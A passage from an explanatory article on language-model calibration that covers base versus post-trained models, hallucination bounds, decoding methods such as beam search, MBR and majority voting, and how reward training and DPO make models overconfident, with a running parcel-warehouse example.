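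Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if the probability of ending in the top class is available at every point in the reply, a small circuit can turn the original token probabilities into the adjusted ones. This shows that the adjustment is easy to represent, but not that training will learn it. Their working hypothesis is that a base model will be calibrated on questions for which it could easily learn to predict its own distribution of answers before writing anything. The model need not predict the correct answer, so anyone can check this condition without an answer key.

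### Tests on base and post-trained models

The hypothesis implies that base models should be calibrated when they answer immediately. They may not be when they write out their reasoning first (chain of thought), because the answer then depends on reasoning they have not yet done. The hypothesis implies nothing about models trained for reward, which no longer maximise a proper score.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematical sets, GSM8K (school word problems) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and two trivia sets, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each prompt contained five examples in one of three styles: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or a chain of thought. Confidence was again the share of samples in the most common answer class.

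Nearly all the base models, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. A model's accuracy did not correlate with its calibration error. A weak base model gets more questions wrong but apparently spreads its probability more widely to match. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions found that calibration improved with size, so the two kinds of test may measure slightly different abilities.

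Many post-trained models were overconfident. The most useful comparison is between three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning on example responses, and one that had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Supervised fine-tuning still maximises the log score, whereas DPO does not use a proper loss. This suggests that the change of objective causes the miscalibration, rather than post-training as such, although one family of models is weak evidence.

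Base models that reasoned before answering were underconfident on mathematics. On GSM8K, the most frequent answer among the samples was almost always right, but it often made up only a small plurality of them. If 60% of the solutions to every problem reach the right answer and the mistakes scatter over many wrong ones, the most frequent answer has a confidence of 0.6 and an accuracy of 100%. The model could lower its loss by moving probability to that answer, but it would have to predict the answer before working through the problem. For a single sampled solution, 0.6 would be the right confidence. Post-trained models with chain of thought were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2.

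To test the hypothesis more directly, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to an existing model, to output the final answer without any working. They did this for five sizes of Qwen2.5 and all three response styles on GSM8K, and measured how far the adapter's distribution was from the original model's distribution of answers. The original model was well calibrated when the two distributions were close. The match was poor and calibration error was high in the chain-of-thought runs and for the smallest model answering in sentences. With only fifteen points, most of the pattern could come from the difference between reasoning and not reasoning. The smallest model's result is more informative because it combined a poor match with high calibration error without any chain of thought.

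The argument applies to the top answer class but not to the whole distribution. Extending it would require a much larger family of adjustments, which Nakkiran and colleagues say is too large to learn efficiently. If a base model gives Leeds a probability of 0.6, that number therefore deserves more trust than how the model divides the other 0.4 among the remaining answers.

### Calibration to a corpus is not calibration to the truth

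Maximum likelihood matches a model to its training text. If 80% of the pages that answer some question repeat the same myth, the log score is best when the model gives the myth a probability of 0.8. For this reason, Nakkiran and colleagues would expect their result to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

Even a corpus without a single error leads to false statements. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday, which no rule would let anyone work out. Their notion of calibration is about text: statements that the model generates with a given probability should appear in real documents with that probability on average. They prove that, with probability at least 99% over training sets,

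rate of false statements ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents and M is the number of facts that appear exactly once in them, divided by n.

The role of M goes back to work by Alan Turing and I. J. Good on estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If 200,000 of a million documents contain a fact found in no other document, then about 20% of new documents will contain a fact that the collection lacks. If a model's output resembles real text, about 20% of it must therefore make claims that are absent from the training documents. The model can't distinguish the true claims from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of that 20% will be false. A model that only repeated its training documents would never state anything false, but it would give all its probability to statements that make up only 80%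 of new text. Its miscalibration would be about 0.20, and the bound would fall to zero.

The proof assumes that each document contains at most one such fact, that all the training documents are true, and that falsehoods greatly outnumber facts. It also assumes that, after training, every unseen statement is about equally likely to be true, though a weaker version tolerates some variation. The result depends mostly on this last assumption, which fails for someone who eats the same lunch every day, because a model could learn the habit and correctly predict next Tuesday's lunch. Kalai and Vempala therefore find no statistical reason for models to get arithmetic wrong or to invent references to books, which a large corpus usually mentions many times. The paper's title is stronger than its theorem, and they warn against reading the result as proof that hallucination is inevitable.

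*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) adds prompts and the option to decline to answer, which the original version lacked. For arbitrary facts with one correct answer, such as birthdays, its lower bound on the error rate is the share of training examples whose question is answered only once, minus 2/364, minus (35 + 6 log N)/√N, minus a miscalibration term δ, where N is the number of training examples. If the share is 20% and δ is zero, the error rate is at least about 8% with a million examples and 18% with a hundred million.

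The term δ is a weak test of calibration because it only compares how often real and generated texts have a model probability above one particular threshold. To explain why training keeps δ small, Kalai and colleagues consider scaling up the probabilities of all outputs above the threshold by a common factor. The slope of the loss with respect to that factor has size δ, so if δ were large, training could easily lower the loss by adjusting the factor. Nakkiran and colleagues apply the same reasoning to answer classes.

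Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They cite several researchers who call it inevitable in general, and reply that a program that answers from a database and a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know", never hallucinates. They also describe work by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, who show that for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

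None of this shows that the model's probabilities are wrong. If a base model is asked for the birthday of someone it has never read about, it should assign roughly 1/365 to every date. Its top date is then right about once in 365 times, as its probability implies. But if a program samples one date and shows it to the user without that probability, the user sees a statement that will probably be false. Abstaining avoids this but makes the model worse at predicting text, because people who write about birthdays seldom write that they don't know them. A model that abstains can therefore be miscalibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense without misleading anyone about its answers.

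### Drift over long generations

During training, a model predicts each token from real text, but when it writes, it continues from its own output. In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) presented early evidence that this damages calibration. They compared the entropy per word of a model's own writing with its average loss on human text, which should be equal if the model is calibrated. Expressed as perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words, GPT-2's figure was 23.7 on human text but rose to 61.2 in its own long generations. Three other models of the period drifted in the same direction.

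Small errors can cause this. Braverman and colleagues prove that if a model's predictions differ from the truth by a divergence of ε per word, the gap between entropy and loss after T words can be as large as a multiple of √(εT). Their remedy is to raise the probability of every complete text to a power 1 + α and rescale. At α = 0, the slope of the loss with respect to α is the loss minus the entropy, so some nonzero α lowers the loss whenever the two differ, and the best α makes them equal. But rescaling requires a sum over every possible text. Training may miss this gain because making the change one token at a time would require the model to predict the entropy of everything that might follow.

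The problem persists in larger models. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured it in four families of base models with up to about 70 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. On prose, large models drifted about as fast as small ones. At the typical rate of improvement, reducing the error tenfold would take about ten billion times as much data. On code, larger models improved moderately.

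The proposed explanation is that a model occasionally writes a token that appeared only once in its training data and has not learned what should follow it. The chance of this is again Turing's quantity, the share of the data that appears once. As the data grows, this share shrinks very slowly if rare items are as common as they are in prose, and faster if they are as uncommon as in code. The predicted rates are close to the measured ones, but with three datasets the match could be partly luck.

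Short answers are mostly unaffected by the drift, since entropy and loss nearly agree over the first few tokens. A base model can therefore be well calibrated on trivia and still become incoherent in a long story. Users rarely see the effect because developers suppress it. Cao and colleagues found that lowering the sampling temperature, which favours likely tokens, reduced entropy but raised the loss on human text, and that instruction tuning did the same. Both make long text more coherent by removing some of the variety the model learned from maximum-likelihood training. Cao and colleagues prove that this tradeoff is avoidable in principle, if one can train predictors of how much entropy will follow each possible next token. Their procedure needs a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary, so it is not yet practical.

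## What is lost when decoding returns only the most probable output?

Decoding is the step in which a program uses the model's probabilities to choose the output the user sees. The simplest method, greedy decoding, takes the most probable next token each time. For the parcel, it starts with "From" (0.40), continues with "Leeds" (0.50) and returns "From Leeds", whose probability is 0.20. The most probable output, or mode, is "York" at 0.26. Greedy decoding misses it because the 0.40 on "From" is later divided among three continuations.

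Beam search keeps several unfinished outputs, extends each with every possible token, and retains the most probable few. With a beam of two, it keeps "From" and "York" after the first step. After the second step, the finished output "York" (0.26) is more probable than "From Leeds" (0.20), so the search returns "York". *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, notes that beam search finds more probable outputs than greedy decoding but does not guarantee the mode. An output that starts with improbable tokens can be dropped from the beam before it is complete.

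Exact search guarantees finding the mode. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) describes a method that relies on the fact that adding a token cannot raise an output's probability. Once the search has found "York" at 0.26, it can abandon "Leeds" (0.24) and "Hull" (0.10) without examining their continuations, and it can abandon "From" after checking that no continuation exceeds 0.20. This is too slow for everyday use, but it shows how often faster methods miss the mode.

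Sampling picks each token at random according to its probability. Over many repetitions, it returns Leeds 60% of the time, York 30% and Hull 10%, so the answer distribution can be estimated from a large set of samples but not from a single one.

Most systems alter the probabilities before they sample. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) treats changing the distribution and drawing from it as separate operations, and only the first can spoil calibration. Suppose the three cities, Leeds, York and Hull, are single tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A sampling temperature of 0.25 raises each probability to the fourth power and rescales, which gives 0.94, 0.06 and 0.0007. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold, then rescales. With a threshold of 0.8, it gives Leeds 0.67, York 0.33 and Hull 0.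 Anyone who estimates confidence by counting samples drawn in either way is measuring the altered distribution.

### Why a calibrated model can have a misleading mode

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model can phrase answer A in ten ways, each with a probability of 6%, and answer B in only one way, with a probability of 15%. The other 25% is scattered over other answers. The most probable output is answer B, although answer A is four times as probable in total. The parcel model's most probable output also names the less probable city, and greedy decoding returned the more probable one only because it failed to find that output.

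Length has a similar effect. If each token of a twenty-token reply has probability 0.7, the whole reply has probability 0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.0008. If the model assigns probability 0.001 to ending the reply immediately, the empty reply is more probable than the full one. Sampling would return an empty reply about once in a thousand attempts, but an exact search for the most probable output would return one every time.

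A biased coin shows why this is not a contradiction. If heads has a probability of 0.7, the most probable sequence of twenty tosses is all heads. It is about 160 times as probable as any particular sequence with 14 heads and 6 tails, but there are 38,760 such sequences, and together they are 240 times as probable as all heads. The mode is quite unlike the sequences that usually occur. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), another survey, describes evidence that searches for a language model's mode often return outputs that are atypical in this sense.

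Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, calculate how little noise in the training data can make a model's mode, its most probable output, a bad one. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, and a fraction ε of the training examples contain one of 10 bad outputs instead. A perfectly trained model gives each good translation a probability of (1 − ε)/20 and each bad output ε/10, so its mode is good as long as ε is below one third. If a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, the threshold drops to about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. Even one bad example in a trillion would then make the mode bad, although only about one in a trillion samples from the same model would be bad.

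Sampling is vulnerable to the opposite kind of noise. In another of their examples, each word of a hundred-word story has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. A typical sample contains ten errors, and only about three samples in 100,000 contain none. The mode has no errors because each word is more likely to be spelled correctly than not. Lower temperatures and truncation are popular because they remove much of this noise, but they also cause the distortion described above.

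### The evidence from machine translation

Stahlberg and Byrne ran exact search on 2,169 sentences with an English-to-German translation model. The model's most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of them and for almost all of those longer than 40 tokens. Greedy decoding failed to find the most probable translation for 73.6% of sentences and a beam of ten failed for 57.7%, but both scored much higher than exact search on BLEU, a 100-point measure of word overlap with a human translation. Greedy decoding scored 29.3, the beam of ten 30.3 and exact search 2.1.

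Ruling out empty translations did not solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required a translation to be at least a quarter as long as its source, many of the most probable translations were only slightly longer than that minimum. A common correction, dividing each log probability by the length, produced translations of about the right length, but exact search still scored slightly below ordinary beam search. They concluded that the problem lay in the model, since it worked well only when the search made errors.

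Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, blamed the search for the single most probable translation. They drew 1,000 samples per sentence from models for English paired with German, Nepali and Sinhala. On text like the training data, the samples included the beam search output for between 54% and 92% of sentences, depending on the language pair. On unfamiliar Nepali and Sinhala text, they included it for only 5% to 8%. Empty translations were also rare. When the 1,000 samples for a sentence included any, they included 1.2 on average. The samples matched human translations in length and word frequencies better than beam search did, which suggests that the models had learned the distribution reasonably well even though their most probable outputs were poor.

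This evidence does not rule out model error as part of the cause. Stahlberg and Byrne cite work by Kumar and Sarawagi that traces short translations to poor calibration, and a model can match average lengths while giving the empty output too much probability. But Yoshida and colleagues found a pattern that is hard to explain by model error alone. In their Chinese-to-English model, the probability of an empty translation fell as the source sentence grew longer, yet the most probable translation was empty more often. The number of reasonable translations grows so quickly with length that the probability of each one falls faster than that of the empty output.

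They also searched for the most probable translation of a given length. For a headline about a bombing in Thailand, the empty translation had a probability of about 0.0004, while the most probable twelve-token translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", had a probability of about 0.00007. When the length was sufficient, the most probable translation of that length was nearly always fluent and relevant, so high probability is compatible with good quality once the empty output is excluded.

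### Does the finding hold for current language models?

Yoshida and colleagues extended exact search to LLaMA-7B, a base model, and found that the mode was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions. Fine-tuning on instructions with complete responses reduced this to 16% in one version, Alpaca, and 7.7% in another, Guanaco, but left other defects. Guanaco's mode was often a piece of the prompt, and for 46 prompts Alpaca's mode was a placeholder meaning "no output". LLaMA's non-empty modes were mostly answers to factual questions with a single answer, which can be worded in only a few ways, so the probability is split among fewer outputs.

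These are small models from 2023. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, tested newer models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo3 families, with up to about 8 billion parameters. They compared eight decoding methods on six benchmarks covering mathematics, science, medicine, code and following instructions, but did not search for the exact mode. Some of these methods are designed to find probable outputs directly, such as best-of-N, which draws N samples and returns the most probable.

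Across questions, more probable outputs were usually more likely to be correct. This correlation was strongest in mathematics and negative for base models on instruction following. Among 32 answers to the same question, however, the correlation was centred on zero, and only the mathematics set had a positive average. Those answers were sampled at a temperature of 0.25, so they were probably all fairly likely, and the correlation may be stronger over a wider range of probabilities. No method reliably beat plain low-temperature sampling on every benchmark, even with its settings chosen in hindsight.

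*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) reports a similar result for beam search guided by the model's own probabilities. Widening the beam from one to four made no difference for a Qwen model, but lowered a Llama model's score by 5.4 points and a Mistral model's by 3.9. The paper attributes this to overestimation, another case of the winner's curse, which gets worse as a search compares more candidates. When a separately trained model scored the candidates instead, the same widening raised all three models' scores, by 3.4 to 8.9 points.

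The finding holds in a weaker form for current models. After instruction tuning, the most probable output is empty much less often, and it may be good when the answer is a short fact. But among several answers to the same question, the most probable one is not reliably the best.

### Choosing an output by its expected usefulness

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses the whole distribution to choose one output. It requires a utility function u(y, h), which measures how good it would be to return h if y were the right output. The rule is to return the h with the highest expected utility,

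Σ_y p(y | x) u(y, h),

where x is the prompt. The method was in use in speech recognition by 2000, and Eikema and Aziz revived it for neural translation using samples. They draw S outputs, treat each in turn as h, and average its utility against all S.

We can compute the full sum for the parcel model. The table uses three utilities. The first is 1 if two outputs are identical and 0 otherwise. The second is word overlap, twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both outputs. The third is 1 if both outputs name the same city.

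| Output returned | Identical output | Word overlap | Same city |
|---|---|---|---|
| York | **0.26** | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Leeds | 0.24 | 0.44 | **0.60** |
| From Leeds | 0.20 | **0.49** | **0.60** |
| From the Leeds warehouse | 0.16 | 0.40 | **0.60** |
| Hull | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| From York | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

The first column is the probability of each output, so the mode scores highest. Searching for the mode is therefore MBR decoding with a utility that is zero for a different wording of the right answer, as Eikema and Aziz point out. Under word overlap, "From Leeds" scores highest because it is most similar to the other Leeds outputs. Under the third utility, any Leeds output is equally good.

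The word-overlap column also shows how a utility can introduce its own bias. "From York" is the least probable output but scores higher than "York" because it shares the word "From" with two Leeds outputs. *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (Müller and Sennrich, 2021) found such biases in practice. Translations were too short with utilities that reward precision and too long with some that reward recall. MBR decoding also overused common words, because a rare word seldom appears in the other samples and so adds little to the overlap score, but beam search overused them more.

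MBR decoding does not favor an odd output just because that output is probable on its own. When about 10% of the training examples were copies of the source sentence, beam search returned copies about half the time and MBR decoding less than 10% of the time. Copies are the kind of noise that Yoshida and colleagues describe, since each source sentence has only one possible copy. MBR decoding also returned fewer hallucinated translations on unfamiliar text.

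MBR decoding does not reliably improve average quality. Eikema and Aziz found that MBR decoding with 30 samples beat beam search on average for Nepali and Sinhala but not for German. They used METEOR, a measure of overlap, as both the utility and the test, which favours MBR decoding. Müller and Sennrich showed that choosing a utility closely related to any one of their measures can improve the score on that measure, and in their own tests MBR decoding did not generally beat beam search. It also takes a lot of computation, because 30 samples require 30 generations and about 900 comparisons.

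*Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) notes that ordinary MBR decoding can return only outputs that the model has generated. Sometimes the best answer is not among them. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to delivery times of 2, 5 and 10 days, and the loss is the squared error. The best single estimate is the mean, 3.7 days, which the model may never have generated. The paper computes such optimal answers directly for tasks whose outputs have a suitable structure.

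### Majority voting

The "same city" column corresponds to majority voting, which researchers call self-consistency. A program samples several outputs, extracts the final answer from each and returns the most common one. If utility is 1 when final answers match and 0 otherwise, the expected utility of an output is the total probability of all outputs with the same final answer. That answer's share of the vote estimates this probability. In the example with ten phrasings, a vote over many samples would choose A.

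Zenn and Geiping found that giving more probable outputs more weight in the vote mostly did worse than a plain vote. They suggest this is because probability and correctness are not correlated among answers to the same question. Weighting also counts probability twice, since probable outputs already appear more often among the samples. Suppose A's 60% were divided among twenty phrasings at 3% each, with B still at 15%. A plain vote would favour A by four to one. In a weighted vote, A would get 20 × 0.03² = 0.018 and B would get 0.15² = 0.0225, so B would win.

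Returning only the most probable output can be a sound decision. If the user must pick a warehouse and every wrong choice is equally bad, Leeds is the right choice whether its probability is 0.6 or 0.9. But a user who sees only "Leeds" can't tell how probable it is, and so can't decide whether to check before sending the van. The vote counts contain that information, and it is lost only if the program that counted the votes discards them.

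### Can the probability of one output measure uncertainty?

Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, argue that a single output is enough for measuring uncertainty, provided that it is the most probable one and its probability is kept. They derive this from a proper scoring rule. If a model's own distribution is taken as the truth, the expected loss of reporting it honestly is a natural measure of uncertainty. Under the log score, this expected loss is the entropy, which is the basis of semantic entropy and related measures. Under the zero-one score, it is the chance that the top output is wrong, 1 − p*, where p* is the probability of the mode. (The formula printed in the paper would actually give p*(1 − p*), but the ordinary zero-one score gives the result they state.)

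Since finding the mode is hard, they use the greedy output instead and call the negative logarithm of its probability G-NLL. For the parcel model, this is −log 0.20 ≈ 1.61, compared with 1.35 for the true mode. G-NLL needs one output and no grouping by meaning, whereas the entropy measures in their comparison used ten samples per question.

The tests of G-NLL covered two sizes of Llama-3.1 and Falcon Mamba, each before and after instruction tuning, on trivia, search-engine questions and elementary mathematics. G-NLL had an average AUROC of 0.721, against 0.707 for the best entropy measure, and came first in 13 of 18 comparisons. It did better on short phrases than on full sentences, where its AUROC was only about 0.6, as one would expect if differences in wording obscure doubt about the answer. The tests somewhat favour G-NLL, because the answer marked right or wrong was the greedy output,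 which is the output G-NLL scores, while entropy describes the whole distribution regardless of which answer the user was shown.

The result is compatible with Zenn and Geiping's. They too found that probability usually predicts correctness when outputs for different questions are compared, as G-NLL does. But they found that it mostly does not predict correctness among outputs for the same question, which are the ones decoding has to compare. The probability of an output can thus help a user decide which questions to check, even if it is a poor guide to which answer to choose.

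AUROC tests only this ranking, not calibration. The greedy output "From Leeds" has a probability of 0.20, but the answer Leeds has 0.60 across all its wordings, so treating 0.20 as confidence in the answer would badly understate it. Aichberger and colleagues describe a version based on the most probable answer class, but it would again require many samples, and they leave open whether it can be estimated efficiently.

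Even that version would give no information about the alternatives, because the zero-one score ignores how a forecaster divides probability among the lower-ranked answers. Suppose one model gives Leeds 0.6, York 0.3 and Hull 0.1, and another gives Leeds 0.6 and forty other towns 0.01 each. Both models get the same score, although a user of the first should ring York next and a user of the second has no obvious next place to ring.

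## Why does training for reward concentrate probability on one answer?

Reinforcement learning changes the model's probabilities, unlike a decoding program, which can discard alternative answers but leaves the model able to produce them. For questions with checkable answers, the usual procedure samples a response from the model (a rollout), gives it a correctness reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and adjusts the parameters to make rewarded responses more probable.

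### Expected reward is a linear score

Suppose the training questions include a thousand parcels, and each prompt gives only the shares that the firm ships from Leeds, York and Hull. If the model names city i with probability pᵢ, and that city is right with frequency qᵢ, the expected reward is

Σᵢ pᵢqᵢ.

The expected reward equals the expected value of the linear score, which is improper. A model that samples cities with their true probabilities therefore earns an average reward of 0.46 per question, while one that always answers "Leeds" earns 0.60.

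The formula is linear, so moving 0.01 of probability from York to Leeds always adds 0.003 to the expected reward, whether Leeds already has 0.60 or 0.95. Under the log score, such a move stops raising the expected score once the probabilities are honest. Common algorithms reinforce a response according to how far its reward exceeds the average. When the probabilities are honest, the average is 0.46, so the expected reward for Leeds is 0.14 above average, while York is 0.16 below and Hull 0.36 below. As Leeds becomes more probable, the average rises toward 0.60, but Leeds stays above it until the other cities have no probability left.

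Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that when a question has several correct answers, a model gets the same reward for always giving one of them as for spreading its probability over all of them. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that, without a penalty, the optimal solutions include some that put all the probability on a single response. Maximizing reward doesn't require this collapse, but plain gradient ascent tends to produce it. In a simple model with one adjustable number per answer, the size of each step is proportional to the answer's current probability, so the gap between a more probable correct answer and a less probable one keeps growing as long as the model still makes mistakes.

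### The penalty for leaving the starting model

Many developers subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. The objective becomes

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the starting model, π is the trained one, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them and β is the weight of the penalty. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one output to another must neither gain nor lose anything. This requires r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) to be the same for every output y, where r(y) is its expected reward. Solving for π gives

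π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β),

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling to a total of 1". *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof and describes the result as the starting model "tilted" by the reward.

Suppose a model splits its probability 60/40 between two answers whose expected rewards are 0.6 and 0.4. With β = 0.1, the optimum multiplies the starting odds of 1.5 to 1 by e^((0.6 − 0.4)/0.1) = e² ≈ 7.4. The new odds are about 11 to 1, or a 92/8 split. The starting model was calibrated, but the optimum is not. The first answer already had more probability because it is right more often, and the reward raises its probability again for the same reason.

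The parcel model behaves in the same way:

| Penalty weight β | Leeds | York | Hull | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.975 | 0.024 | 0.001 | 0.59 |

Increasing the penalty weight β reduces the distortion, but no finite β preserves the calibrated probabilities. All wordings of one answer have the same expected reward, so training changes the relative probabilities of different cities but not those of "Leeds" and "From Leeds".

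The penalty works better when a checker can determine whether each output is right. As β shrinks, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, the starting model with wrong outputs removed and correct ones kept in their original proportions. But a network can't represent every distribution exactly, and the objective may score a bad approximation higher than a good one. In Dymetman's example, three of five outputs are right, and the filtered model gives them probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. One candidate keeps those proportions but gives 7% of its probability to wrong outputs. Another gives 88% to a single correct output and only 2% to wrong ones. Once β falls below about 0.064, the second candidate scores higher because its five-point gain in accuracy outweighs its large loss of variety.

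Dymetman supports this account with a general argument and a toy experiment, so the mechanism is plausible for large models but has not yet been demonstrated in them. The account suggests that lowering β to gain accuracy is risky, and Dymetman notes that some recent work drops the penalty altogether. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that the penalty "merely opposes" a pressure that comes from the objective itself.

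### Preferences and tests that reward guessing

Where no program can check the answers, developers often train on people's preferences, for example with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The DPO loss for one pair of responses is −log σ(βΔ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and β again sets the strength of the tie to the starting model. Δ is the amount by which training has raised the logarithm of the ratio between the preferred response's probability and the rejected one's. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) observes that this loss keeps falling however large Δ becomes. If the label on a pair is always the same, training can therefore always reduce the loss by pushing the two probabilities further apart.

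When raters disagree, the optimum is finite but can still be extreme. If 60% of raters prefer one response, the loss is lowest when σ(βΔ) = 0.6. With β = 0.1, this multiplies the odds of that response over the other by 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58, which turns an even split into 98/2. Raters may also prefer responses that sound confident, according to earlier evidence cited by Huang and colleagues, and a model trained on such preferences learns to drop its hedges.

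Tests create a further incentive to guess. Most benchmarks award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found this kind of grading in nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades responses on a scale, but the rubric may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. A developer who compares models on these scores will therefore favour one that always guesses over an otherwise identical one that abstains when unsure.

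Telling a model not to guess may not stop it from guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

Their remedy is to put a confidence target t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer that is right with probability c then has an expected score of

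c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when c exceeds t. With t = 0.5 the deduction is 1 point, so answering "Leeds" at a probability of 0.6 is worth 0.2 and beats abstaining. With t = 0.75 the deduction is 3 points (the paper prints 2, which does not fit its own formula), and the same answer is worth −0.6.

This would make it worthwhile to abstain, but the expected score is still linear in the model's probabilities, so the best policy is to give the same response every time, either "Leeds" or "I don't know". Neither response preserves the probabilities of York and Hull. Preserving them requires something more, such as a reward that includes a scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues did not train models under both grading schemes to compare them, so their explanation of why hallucinations persist rests on the incentives alone.

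### How much calibration do post-trained models lose?

In an early public demonstration, OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report plotted confidence against accuracy on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. The model was well calibrated before and noticeably less so after. Developers have since largely stopped publishing such comparisons. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in nine model reports, including the 2026 documents for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Their review dates from around May 2026, so it doesn't cover later releases.

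The detailed evidence therefore comes from smaller models with public weights. Huang and colleagues compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 trivia and factual questions. They used greedy decoding and measured each answer's confidence as the geometric mean of its token probabilities. A "confident error" is a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 0.95. The last column, calculated from their counts, gives the accuracy of all answers with at least that confidence.

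| Model | Confident errors | ECE | Overall accuracy | Accuracy at ≥ 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 0.097 → 0.378 | 52% → 42% | 96% → 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 0.042 → 0.400 | 46% → 38% | 97% → 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 | 0.018 → 0.262 | 55% → 46% | 97% → 89% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 0.017 → 0.264 | 58% → 48% | 97% → 89% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 0.066 → 0.371 | 51% → 43% | 96% → 77% |

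Confident errors became 10 to 35 times more common after post-training. The last column shows a less severe change because the post-trained models also gave many more confident answers that were right. Still, answers given a probability of 95% or more were right about as often as they should have been for the base models, but not for the post-trained models.

The confidence measure exaggerates the problem somewhat. If an answer has ten tokens, and the first has a probability of 0.6 while the rest are certain, the geometric mean is 0.95 although the answer itself has a probability of 0.6. The measure therefore overstates confidence in long answers, which would inflate the measured difference if the post-trained models wrote more. This problem affects a second test less. Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each question that had produced a confident error, and in 68% of cases the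 post-trained models kept repeating the same wrong answer. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 with top-p made repetition more likely.

They also attribute most of the increase to changed parameters rather than to the chat format around the user's question, but their counts are mixed. Mistral-7B made 63 confident errors before post-training. Afterward it made 1,630 with the chat format and 864 without it. Removing the format thus eliminated about half of the increase for Mistral-7B, about two thirds for Qwen3-8B and 85% for Llama-3-8B. Even without the format, the post-trained models made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models, so the parameters clearly matter. The exact multiples are less reliable, since Qwen3-8B's is 35.4 in one comparison and 10.0 in another.

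To test whether DPO's unlimited margin is responsible, they trained Mistral-7B for ten passes over the same preference data. Confident errors rose from 1,630 after the first pass to 2,409 after the eighth. A version of DPO that caps the margin produced 35% fewer confident errors after eight passes, but only 2.4% fewer after one. Even with the cap, ECE rose from 0.279 to 0.363 over the ten passes. The unlimited margin therefore worsens overconfidence during prolonged training, but explains little of the overconfidence already present after one pass. Other aspects of DPO may still contribute to that early overconfidence, as the earlier comparison of three Mistral versions suggested.

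### Lost variety and lost error

Concentration also has sources other than reward. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks from 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters. They measured diversity mainly by the average distance in meaning between outputs, computed with a separate text-comparison model. The table gives the changes as percentages of the base model's diversity.

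| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

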